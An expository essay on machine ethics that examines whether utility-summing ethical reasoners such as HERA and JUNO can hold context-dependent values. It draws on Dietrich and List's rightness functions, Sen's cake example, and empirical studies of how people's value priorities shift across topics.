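# Can a utility-based ethical reasoner have values that depend on context?

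## Ethical reasoners that add up utilities, and why context troubles them

Machine ethics is the part of computer science that tries to build moral considerations into the decisions of programs and robots. In one family of designs, someone assigns a number, called a utility, to each consequence that matters. The program works out the consequences of each available action, adds up their utilities, and permits whichever action has the highest total. Such a program is an ethical reasoner, meaning that it takes a situation, a set of actions and an explicit statement of values, and returns the permissible actions. But the same consequence can matter a great deal at seven in the evening and not at all at three in the morning. Can such a program let its values change with the context and remain coherent? And if it does this by replacing one table of utilities with another, what does it lose?

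*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a reasoner designed to save energy in a smart home. Every ten minutes, it checks the house. If a light is on, it calculates the utility of the state with that light off, and switches the light off if the result is above 0. It considers only two consequences. Having the light off is worth 1, because lights use electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and in the evening, and 0 at night, when people do not need to see. The reasoner can also work out that switching off the light does not affect visibility during the day, but causes poor visibility in the evening and at night.

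| | What follows from switching off | Sum | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | light off | 1 | 1 | switch off |
| Evening | light off, poor visibility | 1 − 10 | −9 | leave on |
| Night | light off, poor visibility | 1 + 0 | 1 | switch off |

These verdicts are sensible, but switching the light off has exactly the same consequences in the evening and at night, and the totals differ only because poor visibility has two values. Suppose it had a single value, *v*. To keep the light on in the evening, 1 + *v* must not exceed 0, so *v* must be at most −1. To switch it off at night, 1 + *v* must exceed 0, so *v* must be greater than −1, and no number meets both conditions. Changing the value of the electricity to some other number *e* doesn't help, because the evening requires *e* + *v* to be 0 or less and the night requires the same sum to be more than 0. Replacing addition with another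 formula would fail too, since any rule whose only input is "light off, poor visibility" must return the same answer in both cases.

The daytime case, by contrast, causes no trouble. Day and evening have the same utilities, and the verdicts differ only because the sun is up during the day. The program can represent this as a causal fact without changing its values.

### Explicit values, situations and contexts

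A timer that cuts the light at eleven would do much the same job as this reasoner, but the reasoner's values are written out where someone can read, dispute and change them. The usual way to mark that difference is a classification that the philosopher James Moor laid out for a general audience in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents merely have moral effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or reliability designed into them, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents work from general principles or rules that are "adjusted or interpreted to fit various kinds of situations". Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

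So the timer is implicit and the reasoner explicit, although Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree. In the phrase "adjusted or interpreted", adjusting a principle means changing it, while interpreting it means working out what it implies in the case at hand without changing it. A designer who wants the light to behave well can try either, and much of the disagreement about context in this field is about which one a program should do.

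Dennis and colleagues define three terms that help state the problem exactly. A situation is one particular occasion for a decision, with its time, place, people and available actions. An encoding is the explicit statement of values that the reasoner uses. Here it is a table of two utilities, but in another system it might be a list of prohibitions. A context is a class of similar situations in which the same encoding applies, specified by a logical formula such as "night". For example, a decision at ten past three this morning is a situation that belongs to the context "night". A situation can belong to several contexts at once, as when a fire breaks out at night.

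In their formal definition the reasoner is a function with three inputs: a situation, an encoding and a set of actions. The encoding is thus something that the designer hands to the reasoner, and it can change while the reasoner stays as it was. (JUNO, the agent that Dennis and colleagues built, does just this, changing the values when the context changes.)

### How HERA represents a case

The program that does the adding inside JUNO is HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017), wrote it as a software library that lets a robot assess one case under several moral principles, among them utilitarianism and the principle of double effect, which also looks at what the agent intends. Every principle works on the same kind of model. In the version that Dennis and colleagues use, a utilitarian model of the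 light in the evening would come out something like this:

```
actions:       switch_off, leave_on
background:    day = false, evening = true, night = false
consequences:  lights_off, poor_visibility
mechanisms:    lights_off      := switch_off
               poor_visibility := switch_off and not day
utilities:     u(lights_off) = 1
               u(poor_visibility) = -10
```

Leaving the light on counts as an action, since HERA gives refraining its own variable. Each option makes exactly one action true. The mechanisms are true-or-false equations that determine which consequences follow from the action and the background facts. Lindner and colleagues forbid loops among these equations, so the program can work out first the consequences that depend on the action alone, then those that depend on other consequences.

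The mechanisms matter more than this small example suggests. Lindner and colleagues model a boat that will sink unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard, which would save the other three passengers. In their equations, the boat sinks if nobody is thrown overboard, the biggest person dies if thrown *or* if the boat sinks, and the other three die if the boat sinks. The biggest person therefore dies either way, which a modeller who simply listed "one death" against "three deaths" would have missed.

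With the consequences settled, the utilitarian rule is short. Write cons(*w*) for everything that holds in option *w*, including the consequences that fail to occur. Then

$$U(w)=\sum_{c\,\in\,\mathrm{cons}(w)}u(c)$$

and an option $w_p$ is permissible if and only if $U(w_p)\ge U(w_i)$ for every available option $w_i$. If two options tie for the highest total, both are permissible.

The sum includes consequences that don't occur, because they can have utilities too. In the trolley case, throwing a switch kills one person and spares five. Lindner and colleagues assign −1 to the one death and +1 to its absence, and −5 to the five deaths and +5 to their absence. Throwing the switch then totals −1 + 5 = 4, and refraining totals 1 − 5 = −4, so only throwing it is permissible.

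This rule compares options with one another, whereas the energy saver compared a single total with 0. Leaving the light on produces neither of the two listed consequences, so its total is 0, and switching off is better whenever its total is above 0. The two rules therefore differ only on an exact tie, where HERA permits both actions and the energy saver leaves the light on. The proof that no single value of *v* works still holds. To forbid switching off in the evening, 1 + *v* must be below 0, and to permit it at night, the same sum must be at least 0.

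### Where the context gets lost

HERA assigns a utility to each variable separately and defines the utility of a combination as the sum of the utilities of its parts. The designer of the light therefore can't specify that poor visibility is bad *when it is evening*. The model includes the background facts, and the mechanisms can use them, but the utility of a consequence does not depend on them.

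Giving "night" a utility of its own, say +10 to cancel the −10, would not change how the options compare. It is night whether the light goes off or stays on, so both options gain 10 and the difference between them stays the same.

A more interesting idea is to let the robot learn the number. Lindner and colleagues extend HERA to a robot that is unsure what people value. The robot holds several models, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities when people praise or scold. Praise for a thing has a probability of 0.8 in a model where that thing is good and 0.2 otherwise; scolding has a probability of 0.8 where the thing is bad and 0.2 otherwise. In the light example, suppose the robot starts out evenly split on whether a dark house is good or bad. In the evening someone complains about the dark, and the robot moves to 80% for "bad". At night someone is grateful for the dark, and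 it moves back to 50%. Both pieces of feedback were accurate, but the robot has learned nothing from them, because the method assumes that people's values are uncertain but fixed, and here they vary with the hour.

One response is to describe the house more fully. Presumably nobody in it cares about visibility for its own sake. They want to read, cook and get down the stairs without falling, and at night they are doing none of these things. If the model included enough such consequences, each might need only one utility, and context would affect the outcome through the model's mechanisms, as daylight already does.

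An encoding that never mentions contexts is attractive in principle but hard to write, because current systems can analyse context only to a limited extent, as Dennis and colleagues observe. Dennis and Fisher (2018) made a related point about values in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. The aim may be human well-being, but that is not easy to capture in a function, so designers fall back on more concrete features. "Poor visibility" is a stand-in of this sort, and it is a good one only for part of the day. Lindner and colleagues list the need to engineer HERA's models by hand as a limitation, and Nallur (2020) objected in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that an agent using HERA cannot modify its causal graph when it meets a new context.

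Hand-written utilities are also easy to get wrong. Nallur remarked that a small typing error could reverse the priorities of another robot, which scored violations of Asimov's laws. Similarly, if someone left out the minus sign in front of the 10 in the light example, the total for an evening in the dark would become 11.

All of these systems are research prototypes. Dennis and colleagues call their framework a proof of concept, and IMMANUEL, the robot built around HERA, discusses moral dilemmas with people. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 48 ethical machines in the literature. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, judged that reasoning from consequences may well be the most popular approach in the field, and that many systems that take this approach simply sum utilities. Nearly half of the papers they examined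 that start from a stated ethical theory contained no evaluation.

Most deployed AI systems learn their values from data instead. Machine ethics has moved in the same direction. According to the count in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), papers that use learning from rewards have become steadily more common since 2020. Even when a company writes down its intentions, the text may play a different role from a utility table. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in prose the values that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the document in training. Context remains a problem even without utility tables, though. *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that systems combining several ethical theories need to consider the particulars of the context as well as the support each theory has.

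### Two meanings of "a fixed global ordering"

The example of the light seems to prove that a reasoner with context-dependent values cannot have a fixed global ordering, meaning one ranking that holds in every context. Whether it does depends on what the reasoner is ranking.

It might rank consequences alone, such as "light off, poor visibility" and "light on, good visibility", with no mention of when they occur. The second must rank above the first in the evening but below it at night. No single ranking can do both, which is why no number could work for *v*.

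Or it might rank outcomes described together with their context. "Light off, poor visibility, evening" and "light off, poor visibility, night" are then separate items and can rank far apart. In the smart home, light off by day and light off at night rank highest, at 1, light on at any hour comes next, at 0, and light off in the evening comes last, at −9. This ranking gives the right verdict in all three contexts and never has to change.

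So the light rules out a fixed global ordering of the first kind but not one of the second. People who call context-dependent values incoherent because no single ordering can contain them usually mean the first kind. They need not disagree with people who reply that a single function can represent such values, because those people mean the second kind.

However, the second kind contains more than the verdicts require. To run the light, the program only needs to compare off with on in the evening, and off with on at night. The list also ranks a dark night above a lit evening, a choice the program will never face.

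## Finding out what changes with the context, and whether one ordering can capture it

The right action can differ between two situations even when the values are the same. The house light, for instance, needed no change of values between day and evening. It therefore helps to identify what changed before choosing a design. Four things might have changed, and each requires a different repair.

### Four kinds of change

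The simplest possibility is that the facts have changed and the values haven't. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz uses the example of people carrying umbrellas only on wet days to separate two things that are both called "reasons". Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but hardly anyone cares about rain for its own sake. People care about staying dry and warm and, to a lesser degree, having both hands free, and these matter as much on a dry day as on a wet one. The rain only affects whether an umbrella helps keep them dry and warm. So the designer should first ask whether the same action has different consequences in the two situations. If it does, one set of utilities may account for both verdicts, with the difference written into the causal model.

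If the consequences are the same, one of them may have become more or less important. *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017), by the economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List, whose work Schwarz was discussing, describes a moral theory on which parents should promote the welfare of all children, but that of their own children twice as much. Alf is Alfie's parent and Bert is Bertie's. Suppose that one outing would give Alfie 4 units of welfare and Bertie 1, while another would give Alfie 2 and Bertie 4. For Alf, the first outing scores 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 and the second 2 × 2 + 4 = 8, so he should choose the first. For Bert, the scores are 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 and 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, so he should choose the second. Each child's welfare is good whoever is choosing, and only the relative weight of the two changes. We can test for this kind of change by asking, *would people still want this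 consequence (or still want to avoid it), but give up a different amount of something else for it?* The comparison with something else is essential because doubling every utility in a table changes no verdict. Poor visibility in the smart home is the extreme case, because at night people would give up nothing to avoid it.

A consequence can also turn from good to bad, or from bad to good. Dietrich and List quote the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, for whom the illegality of an action usually counts against it but sometimes counts in its favour, as when people break a law to protest that it has no business regulating private life. To detect this, imagine two actions that differ in this one respect and ask: *which of them is better in each situation?* If the answer reverses, the utility must change its sign as well as its size. (Dancy's wider claim, that any feature's moral weight may depend on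 the features around it, makes trouble for adding up utilities in general.)

Finally, what is right can depend on which options are available. At a dinner party, a guest may politely take a medium-sized piece of cake while a bigger one is still on the plate, but not once the bigger one has gone. We can test for this by removing an option that was already impermissible and checking whether the verdict on any other option changes. It never does for a reasoner that gives each option a fixed total and permits the highest.

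The answers to all four questions depend on how the designer describes the consequences. "Carrying an umbrella" seems to turn from good to bad when the sky clears, but this change disappears if the description mentions staying dry. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of duelling, which was once the proper response to a threat to a man's honour and is now a crime in many countries. The value of "fought a duel" has changed from good to bad, but the value of "upheld his honour" may be much the same if what changed is which conduct upholds it.

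The same review describes a care robot that moves from a patient's room to one where a relative is waiting, and may need different values in each. If the robot reads out a test result, the patient learns about her own health, but the relative learns something private about another person. Those are different consequences, so a single utility for breaches of privacy may be enough. So it makes sense to describe consequences in terms of what people care about for its own sake, as far as the program can detect it, and to look for changed values only in the differences this doesn't explain.

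### Sen's cake and the test for a ranking

Whether one ordering can capture a set of verdicts has an exact answer. Dietrich and List start with the set of all options an agent might ever choose. A choice context *K* is one occasion for choosing, and [*K*] is the set of options available on that occasion. (Dennis and colleagues would call this a situation, not a context.) For each *K*, a rightness function *R* gives the set of permissible options *R*(*K*), which is a subset of [*K*]. If *R*(*K*) is empty, the agent faces a moral dilemma. The function records only verdicts, so two people with the same function may have quite different reasons for them.

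A relation ≿, read "ranks at least as high as", represents the rightness function if it gives the right answer on every occasion:

$$R(K)=\{x\in[K] : x\succsim y \ \text{ for all } y\in[K]\}$$

HERA's utilitarian rule has exactly this form, with ≿ comparing the totals.

The cake example is due to the economist Amartya Sen. Politeness forbids a guest to take the biggest piece, which gives these two verdicts:

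- from big, medium and small, the medium and small pieces are permissible;
- from medium and small, only the small piece is permissible.

Suppose a single ranking of the pieces yields both verdicts. On the first occasion, medium and small are both permissible, so each must rank at least as high as the other, which means they tie. On the second, small is permissible and medium is not, so small must rank strictly above medium. These requirements contradict each other, so no such ranking exists. The argument doesn't use numbers, so it rules out a ranked list as well as a table of utilities.

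Dietrich and List state the general condition in an appendix, adapting a theorem that Marcel Richter published in 1971. The condition applies to any occasion *K* and any option *x* available on it. If, for each option *y* available in *K*, there is some occasion (perhaps a different one for each *y*) on which *x* is permissible while *y* is available, then *x* must be permissible in *K*. Some relation represents the rightness function if and only if this condition holds for every such *K* and *x*. If *x* is ever permissible while *y* is available, *x* must rank at least as high as *y*. When *x* ranks at least as high as every option in *K*, the ranking provides no basis for forbidding *x* there.

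The medium piece fails the condition. It was permissible when all three pieces were on the plate, so it ought to be permissible when only medium and small remain, but politeness forbids it.

Passing the test guarantees that a relation between pairs of options reproduces the verdicts, but that relation may not be an ordering. Dietrich and List describe a rule called satisficing utilitarianism, on which an option is permissible if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. Given options with totals of 100, 85 and 70, the rule forbids the option with 70, because 70 is less than 80. Given only 85 and 70, it permits both, because 0.8 × 85 is 68. The relation "has at least 0.8 times the welfare of" reproduces all these verdicts. Under this relation, 100 ties with 85, and 85 ties with 70, but 100 ranks strictly above 70. If each option had a single number and the reasoner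 permitted the highest, those two ties would mean that 100 also tied with 70. A designer who wants a utility table must therefore check for more than Richter's condition.

### How far to redescribe the options

The natural reply to Sen is that "medium piece" was a bad description. Taking the biggest piece on offer is rude, whatever its size, and the medium piece is the biggest on the second occasion but not on the first. An ordering that ranks "a piece that is not the biggest on offer" above "the biggest piece on offer" produces both verdicts, as well as sensible verdicts for plates that nobody has thought about yet.

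Sometimes a redescription like this is plainly right. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedure, and against the same reform if they have not. No ranking of "reform" and "no reform" fits both votes, but a ranking that distinguishes a reform passed properly from one passed improperly does, and most people would say it also describes what the professor cares about.

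But the same move works for any set of verdicts. If we replace each option *x* with the pair "*x* on occasion *K*", each new option occurs on only one occasion, so it can't be ranked inconsistently across occasions. A ranking that puts all the permissible pairs above all the impermissible ones then reproduces the rightness function exactly. Dietrich and List object that this ranking only restates the verdicts in another format.

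This is a practical problem for anyone checking a reasoner. Suppose a program picks the apple from an apple, a banana and a coconut, but picks the banana when offered only the apple and the banana. No ranking of the fruits allows this, so the tester learns that either the program is faulty or something besides the fruit matters. But if the programmer can count "an apple with a coconut nearby" and "an apple with no coconut nearby" as different options, the program would pass whatever it picked. A ranking of piece-and-occasion pairs also doesn't cover new cases. If a fourth, larger piece of cake is added to the plate, the ranking has no entry for it, whereas the rule about the biggest piece on offer still works.

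So redescription needs a limit. The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), allowed two outcomes to count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last big piece and taking a modest one differ in greed, which it is reasonable to care about, so Broome's rule lets the designer separate them. Nobody has reason to care about a nearby coconut, so the two apples remain the same option. The rule requires someone to judge first which differences are worth caring about, and the ordering cannot then serve as evidence for that judgement. But a designer has to make such judgements anyway, and the rule requires a stated reason for each distinction.

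To "consequentialize" a moral theory is to rewrite it as a ranking of outcomes together with the instruction to bring about the best available one. If every theory could be rewritten this way, calling a theory consequentialist would convey nothing about it. In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown therefore set formal conditions on the rewriting, including that one ranking must serve all agents and that some option must always be permissible, and concluded that "there are in fact limits to consequentialization". Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore, who let the ranking depend on who is acting, hold that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Dietrich and List reply that such a ranking still can't account for the cake example, because rudeness there depends on what else is on the plate, not on who is choosing.

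They themselves include in an option everything that belongs to the consequences of choosing it, and keep the context, including the alternatives, separate. The same option can then occur in different contexts, so we can ask whether it is permissible in one and still permissible in another. Their 2016 paper gives three reasons for not simply defining options as bundles of whatever matters to the agent. An observer doesn't know in advance what matters to the agent, the agent may attend to different features on different occasions, and the medium piece of cake is, in a perfectly good sense, the same piece whatever lies next to it. The first reason is weaker for an ethical reasoner, because somebody deliberately writes down its values. The third is stronger, because a program's sensors will detect a medium-sized piece of cake, and something has to work out whether it is the biggest.

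### Which properties matter, and how they matter

Dietrich and List propose to keep the simple options and to move the ordering somewhere else. They split a moral theory into two parts. One part specifies, for each occasion *K*, which properties matter; call that set *N*(*K*). The other is a weighing relation ⊵, which specifies which bundles of properties outweigh which others. Write *N*(*x*, *K*) for those relevant properties that option *x* actually has on occasion *K*. Then

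$$R(K)=\{x\in[K] : N(x,K)\trianglerighteq N(y,K)\ \text{ for all } y\in[K]\}$$

Some properties depend only on the option, such as whether a meal is vegetarian. Others depend only on the occasion, such as whether a menu offers at least two dishes. Others depend on both, such as whether a dish has the most calories of any on the menu. Properties of the last two kinds are "context-related".

Suppose the only relevant property of a piece of cake is being "polite", meaning that it is not the biggest on offer, and that having this property outweighs lacking it. With three pieces, the medium and small ones are polite and the big one is not. With two pieces, only the small one is polite. Both verdicts follow from a single fixed ranking of properties rather than pieces.

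The same device can handle a case in which lives are at stake. Dietrich and List take the case from Larry Temkin's work, in a version by Alex Voorhoeve. An agent can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose the options yield total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, respectively. Many people would choose the 10,000 over the one, and the billions over the 10,000, because total welfare is greater. But they would save the one over the billions, because letting someone die to spare others a very slight impairment seems disrespectful. These three choices form a cycle, so no ordering of the options fits them.

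Dietrich and List add a property, "disrespectful", which the slight benefit has only when curing the terminal illness is also possible. Any bundle without this property ranks above any bundle with it, and otherwise more welfare is better. All three verdicts follow from this ordinary ordering of bundles. When all three options are open, the slight benefit is disrespectful, and the same ordering ranks saving the 10,000 first.

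Context can enter this framework in two places. The set of relevant properties may vary from one occasion to another, which Dietrich and List call context-variance. Or the set may stay the same but include context-related properties, which they call context-relatedness. Their 2016 paper illustrates the difference with four people choosing fruit from a basket. Bonnie always wants the largest fruit. Pauline wants a large fruit too, but first of all avoids taking the last of any kind. Coco doesn't care which fruit he gets unless the smell of chocolate makes him hungry, and then he wants the largest. William behaves like Pauline until he smells chocolate, and then like Bonnie. Here is what each of them takes from two baskets:

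| | Relevant properties | Two small apples, one big banana | The same, plus a small chocolate-covered pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | size | banana | banana |
| Pauline | size and politeness | an apple | an apple |
| Coco | none; size if there is chocolate | any fruit | banana |
| William | size and politeness; only size if there is chocolate | an apple | banana |

Pauline's choices are context-related, Coco's are context-variant, William's are both, and Bonnie's are neither. Dietrich and List suggest that context-variance often accompanies lapses of rationality, such as susceptibility to framing, while context-relatedness often accompanies more sophisticated behavior, such as following social norms. They don't claim that this always holds, and it would be a poor rule for moral theories, because someone who thinks that different social practices make different things matter has a context-variant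 theory but isn't necessarily confused.

One cannot tell from a theory's verdicts alone whether it is context-variant. Dietrich and List prove that if any pair of relevant properties and weighing relation yields a rightness function, then so does some pair in which the relevant properties never vary. William's case shows how the conversion works. Suppose that size, politeness and "there is chocolate in the basket" all count on every occasion. William ranks bundles that include the chocolate property by size alone, and bundles that lack it by politeness first and then by size. The relevant properties are now constant and his choices are the same as before, but the relevant properties now include a fact about the basket. The reverse conversion is not always possible, since the cake verdicts, for example, cannot be derived from properties of the pieces alone.

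Context might also enter through the weighing relation itself, as with Alf and Bert. The theory can use one formula when Alf is choosing and another when Bert is. It can also count the parent's identity as a relevant property and use a single, longer formula. Or it can replace "Alfie's welfare" and "Bertie's welfare" with "the welfare of the agent's own child" and "the welfare of the other child", so that 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ is right for both parents. All three versions give the same verdicts, but the last is the shortest and comes closest to the reason a parent would give.

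This approach still needs a limit on which properties count as relevant. If "being option *x* on occasion *K*" may count, then every rightness function has a representation of this kind too, and an equally empty one. Dietrich and List accept this, and say that one must first decide which properties are admissible, perhaps because they are natural, simple or salient to human beings. Schwarz finds no informative account in their work of what makes one property rather than another the one that matters. Suppose that someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and that the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. "Red cup" then predicts the choice as well as "tastes of coffee" does. Schwarz adds that cases like the cake don't need a varying set of properties, and Pauline's case supports this.

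A designer can partly answer the puzzle about the cups by serving the coffee in a blue one. Each proposed property implies verdicts about cases that nobody has considered yet. The designer can ask people about those cases, but the formal framework cannot supply their answers.

### Do people's priorities really change?

The claim that context changes what people value is partly that different values come up in different contexts. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) had two small groups of annotators read Dutch citizens' opinions on lifting COVID-19 restrictions and on a municipality's energy policy, and list the values for each topic. The COVID lists included mental health and belonging to a group, while the energy lists included landscape preservation and energy independence. Two policy experts then rated how much it would help a policymaker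 to know citizens' preferences about each value, without knowing which list it came from. They rated each topic's own values much more useful for that topic than the other topic's values, and more useful than the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten general values, such as security and tradition.

There were only two raters, and they discussed their disagreements between two rounds of rating. The result also concerns which values are relevant, so in Dietrich and List's terms it bears on *N*(*K*), not on the weighing relation. Liscio and colleagues suggest that someone who generally puts freedom before safety might reverse the order in a pandemic, but they offer this as an illustration and did not test it.

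*Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (2021), a preliminary study of people who use health apps, found that the same people rated values differently when the questions concerned such apps than when the questions were general. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a much larger project, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, which recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a general questionnaire about their values and also ranked the values that bore on concrete questions. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would put first in a concrete case about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

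The order of values also reversed between topics. Conformity received more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). These figures are averages over participants who picked their own topics and questions, so they do not show that any one person's ranking changed. Yao and colleagues also used a language model to translate the values people chose into the questionnaire's categories, and errors in that step would lower the 53% figure. The general pattern is still hard to reconcile with one ranking of abstract values that governs every case.

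They found that priorities were most alike among people of the same culture who were dealing with the same topic, and differed more across topics, even within a culture. This may be their most useful finding for a designer. If it holds up, a topic such as family or work is a sensible first guess at a class of situations that can share an encoding.

A change in the values people express is weaker evidence of context-dependent values than a change in what they actually value. In interviews for *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how self-presentation varies between relationships, participants could consider a value important and still recognise that they had barely expressed it in a particular conversation. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) formally models a person's commitments separately from the process that turns them into answers. Research on survey methods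 and decisions suggests that a question's format can alter how people trade values off, and that its framing can alter which considerations they notice. Anyone comparing two contexts should therefore ask the same question in the same form in both, because otherwise a difference in the answers may come from the questionnaire.

It also matters whether one asks what people do or what is right, because language models answer the two questions very differently. For *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers described someone who witnesses a crime, and varied the crime's severity and how close the witness was to the culprit, from stranger to family member. They gave 1,296 prompts to six models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, which newer models have since overtaken. When asked whether it is right to report the crime, or whether they would report it themselves,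 the models said yes more than 90% of the time on average. When asked whether people report it, they said yes about half the time. They said yes less often the closer the relationship was, and their explanations mentioned loyalty more. These predictions matched the judgements of four people on 80 of the scenarios fairly well, but nobody observed real witnesses. Reporting a crime also has a more obvious official answer than most dilemmas do. Even so, a designer who filled in a rightness function from the models' predictions would include a strong effect of family loyalty that is almost absent from the models' moral judgements.

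## Switching the utilities when the context changes

JUNO, the agent that Dennis, Bentzen, Lindner and Fisher built around HERA, changes the utilities HERA uses but not how HERA adds them up. When night falls, JUNO gives HERA a model in which being able to see has a lower utility.

Dennis and colleagues define their basic unit, the context specification, as a pair ⟨φ, *f*⟩. The guard φ is a formula, such as "night", that is true whenever the context applies. The function *f* takes an encoding and returns a version suited to situations where φ is true. For the energy-saving light, day and evening share one function and night has another. Both functions ignore the encoding they receive and return a complete new table. Replacing the whole table is manageable with two utilities, but JUNO works with larger models, and its updates change only parts of them.

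### The default model and its updates

A JUNO model contains the information HERA uses to apply several moral principles. It lists the actions, background facts, consequences, mechanisms and utilities, along with the moral patients (the people whose treatment matters), whether each consequence is good or bad for each patient, and the system's goals. An update can reset utilities and effects on patients, and add goals and facts, but it can't change the available actions or the mechanisms.

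Dennis and colleagues give this example, for a house that controls its lights and can evacuate its residents:

```
default:   u(safe) = 50
           u(electricity_consumed) = -1
           u(can_see) = 10
           safe is good for the residents
           goals: safe
           facts: none

day:       add the fact can_see

night:     u(can_see) = 0
           u(awake) = -1
           awake is bad for the residents
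```

Evening has no entry, so in the evening the default applies unchanged. Suppose that lights use electricity and let people see, and that there is no fire. Everyone is then safe whatever the lights do, and the 50 for safety can be left out of the comparison:

| | Model in force | Lights on | Lights off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | default | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | on |
| Day | default + day | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 | off |
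| Night | default + night | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | off |

The −1 for being awake matters only for actions that would wake somebody. If having the lights on at night woke somebody, the total would be −2. An evacuation would certainly wake people, but a loss of 1 is trivial compared with the 50 for getting them to safety.

The day update only adds the fact that people can see, which is the first of the four kinds of change in the previous section, and contains no values. The night update makes seeing less important. JUNO handles both with the same device, which is convenient for the programmer. But a list of contexts therefore doesn't show where values change, and anyone reviewing the values has to open each update to find out.

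Updates are partial so that they can be combined. If every context had a full table, the designer would also have to write a separate table for each combination of contexts, such as a fire at night. Ten contexts that can occur in any mixture have 1,024 combinations. With partial updates, the designer writes ten lists of differences, and JUNO applies the relevant ones in turn. Anything an update doesn't mention keeps its default value, so the designer can raise the default utility of safety from 50 to 100 with one edit, and the change applies in every context that doesn't set its own value.

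JUNO always applies these updates to the default model, not to the model that was last in force. If it carried the old model forward, the first night would set the value of seeing to 0 and the day update wouldn't restore it, so the next evening a lit room would score −1 against 0 for a dark one. Updates also have no way to remove the facts and goals they add, so after the first sunrise the model would permanently contain "can see", and switching on a light would never appear to help anybody see. Because updates can't undo these additions, Dennis and colleagues keep the default model minimal. Starting from the default model each time also means that the values in force depend only on which guards are true now, as long as the updates don't clash.

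### One turn of the cycle

The reset is one step in a cycle that JUNO repeats while it runs. Suppose evening has just turned into night, the lights are on, and the house can leave them on or turn them off.

1. *Perceive.* The agent takes in the current facts from its environment and drops any perceived belief that it no longer observes. "Evening" goes and "night" arrives.
2. *Infer.* Rules add further beliefs that follow from these. A rule can also record an obligation to do something at a later point.
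3. *Reset.* The default model replaces the current one, so seeing is worth 10 again.
4. *Update.* The agent checks the guard of every context specification against its beliefs and applies each update whose guard is true. Only "night" is, so seeing drops to 0 and being awake to −1.
5. *Build the HERA model.* JUNO constructs one option for each action, together with the facts it believes. It also works out each action's goals.
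6. *Find the permissible actions.* HERA totals −1 for lights on and 0 for lights off, so only lights off is permissible. If several actions were permissible, JUNO would select one of them, and if none were, it would do nothing.
7. *Act.* The lights go off.
8. *Clean up.* Further rules remove beliefs that the action has made obsolete, such as an obligation it has just discharged.

The fifth step concerns the goals of each action, which HERA's Kantian principle requires as input. Dennis and colleagues found that users had difficulty specifying these goals, because doing so could require a strong grasp of the causal network. In JUNO, users therefore specify only the goals of the system as a whole. A consequence then counts as a goal of an action if it is one of the system's goals and the action causes it.

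Dennis and colleagues also prove that the switching works as the designer specified. If an applicable update assigns a utility to a consequence, the HERA model uses that utility, and every utility in the model comes from either the default or a context that currently applies. The cycle also ensures that JUNO performs only actions that HERA has judged permissible, except for doing nothing. This exception doesn't matter for a utilitarian agent, because one of its options always has the highest total utility. But a principle that only forbids actions may forbid all of them, and the agent then does nothing without any check on whether that is acceptable.

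JUNO treats anything missing from its beliefs as false. If the clock fails and "night" is never added to those beliefs, the guard stays false and the house keeps its default values. The defaults therefore also apply in situations that the sensors fail to recognise, which is a good reason to choose them cautiously. With the numbers above, a failed clock would leave the lights on all night, which is less harmful than leaving people on the stairs in the dark.

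### When two contexts apply at once

Applying updates one after another raises an obvious worry, because if two of them set the same value, the later one wins. Dennis and colleagues deal with this by requiring the set of context specifications to be consistent. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the utilities that two updates set, and φ₁ and φ₂ for their guards. If φ₁ and φ₂ can be true together, then

$$u_1(c)=u_2(c)\quad\text{for every consequence } c \text{ that both updates mention}$$

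and the same must hold for the effects on moral patients. The two updates can otherwise differ as much as the designer likes. A fire update that removes the cost of leaving the house is compatible with the night update, because they set different values, and during a fire at night both apply.

Suppose, though, that the designer decides it is good for people to be awake in a fire and gives "awake" a utility of 5 in the fire update. The night update gives it −1, and both updates apply when there is a fire at night. If JUNO applied night first and fire second, ringing a bell to wake the residents would gain 5. In the opposite order, it would lose 1. Whether the house rang the bell could then depend on the order in which someone typed the contexts. The consistency condition rules out this pair of updates.

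Adding a third context, "night and fire", in which being awake is worth 5, doesn't resolve the conflict, because "night" is also true whenever "night and fire" is, and the two updates still assign different utilities to being awake. A specific context can override the default but never a more general context. The designer has to change the guard of the night update to "night and not fire" and extend it for every later exception, and a guard with six exceptions is no longer easy to read.

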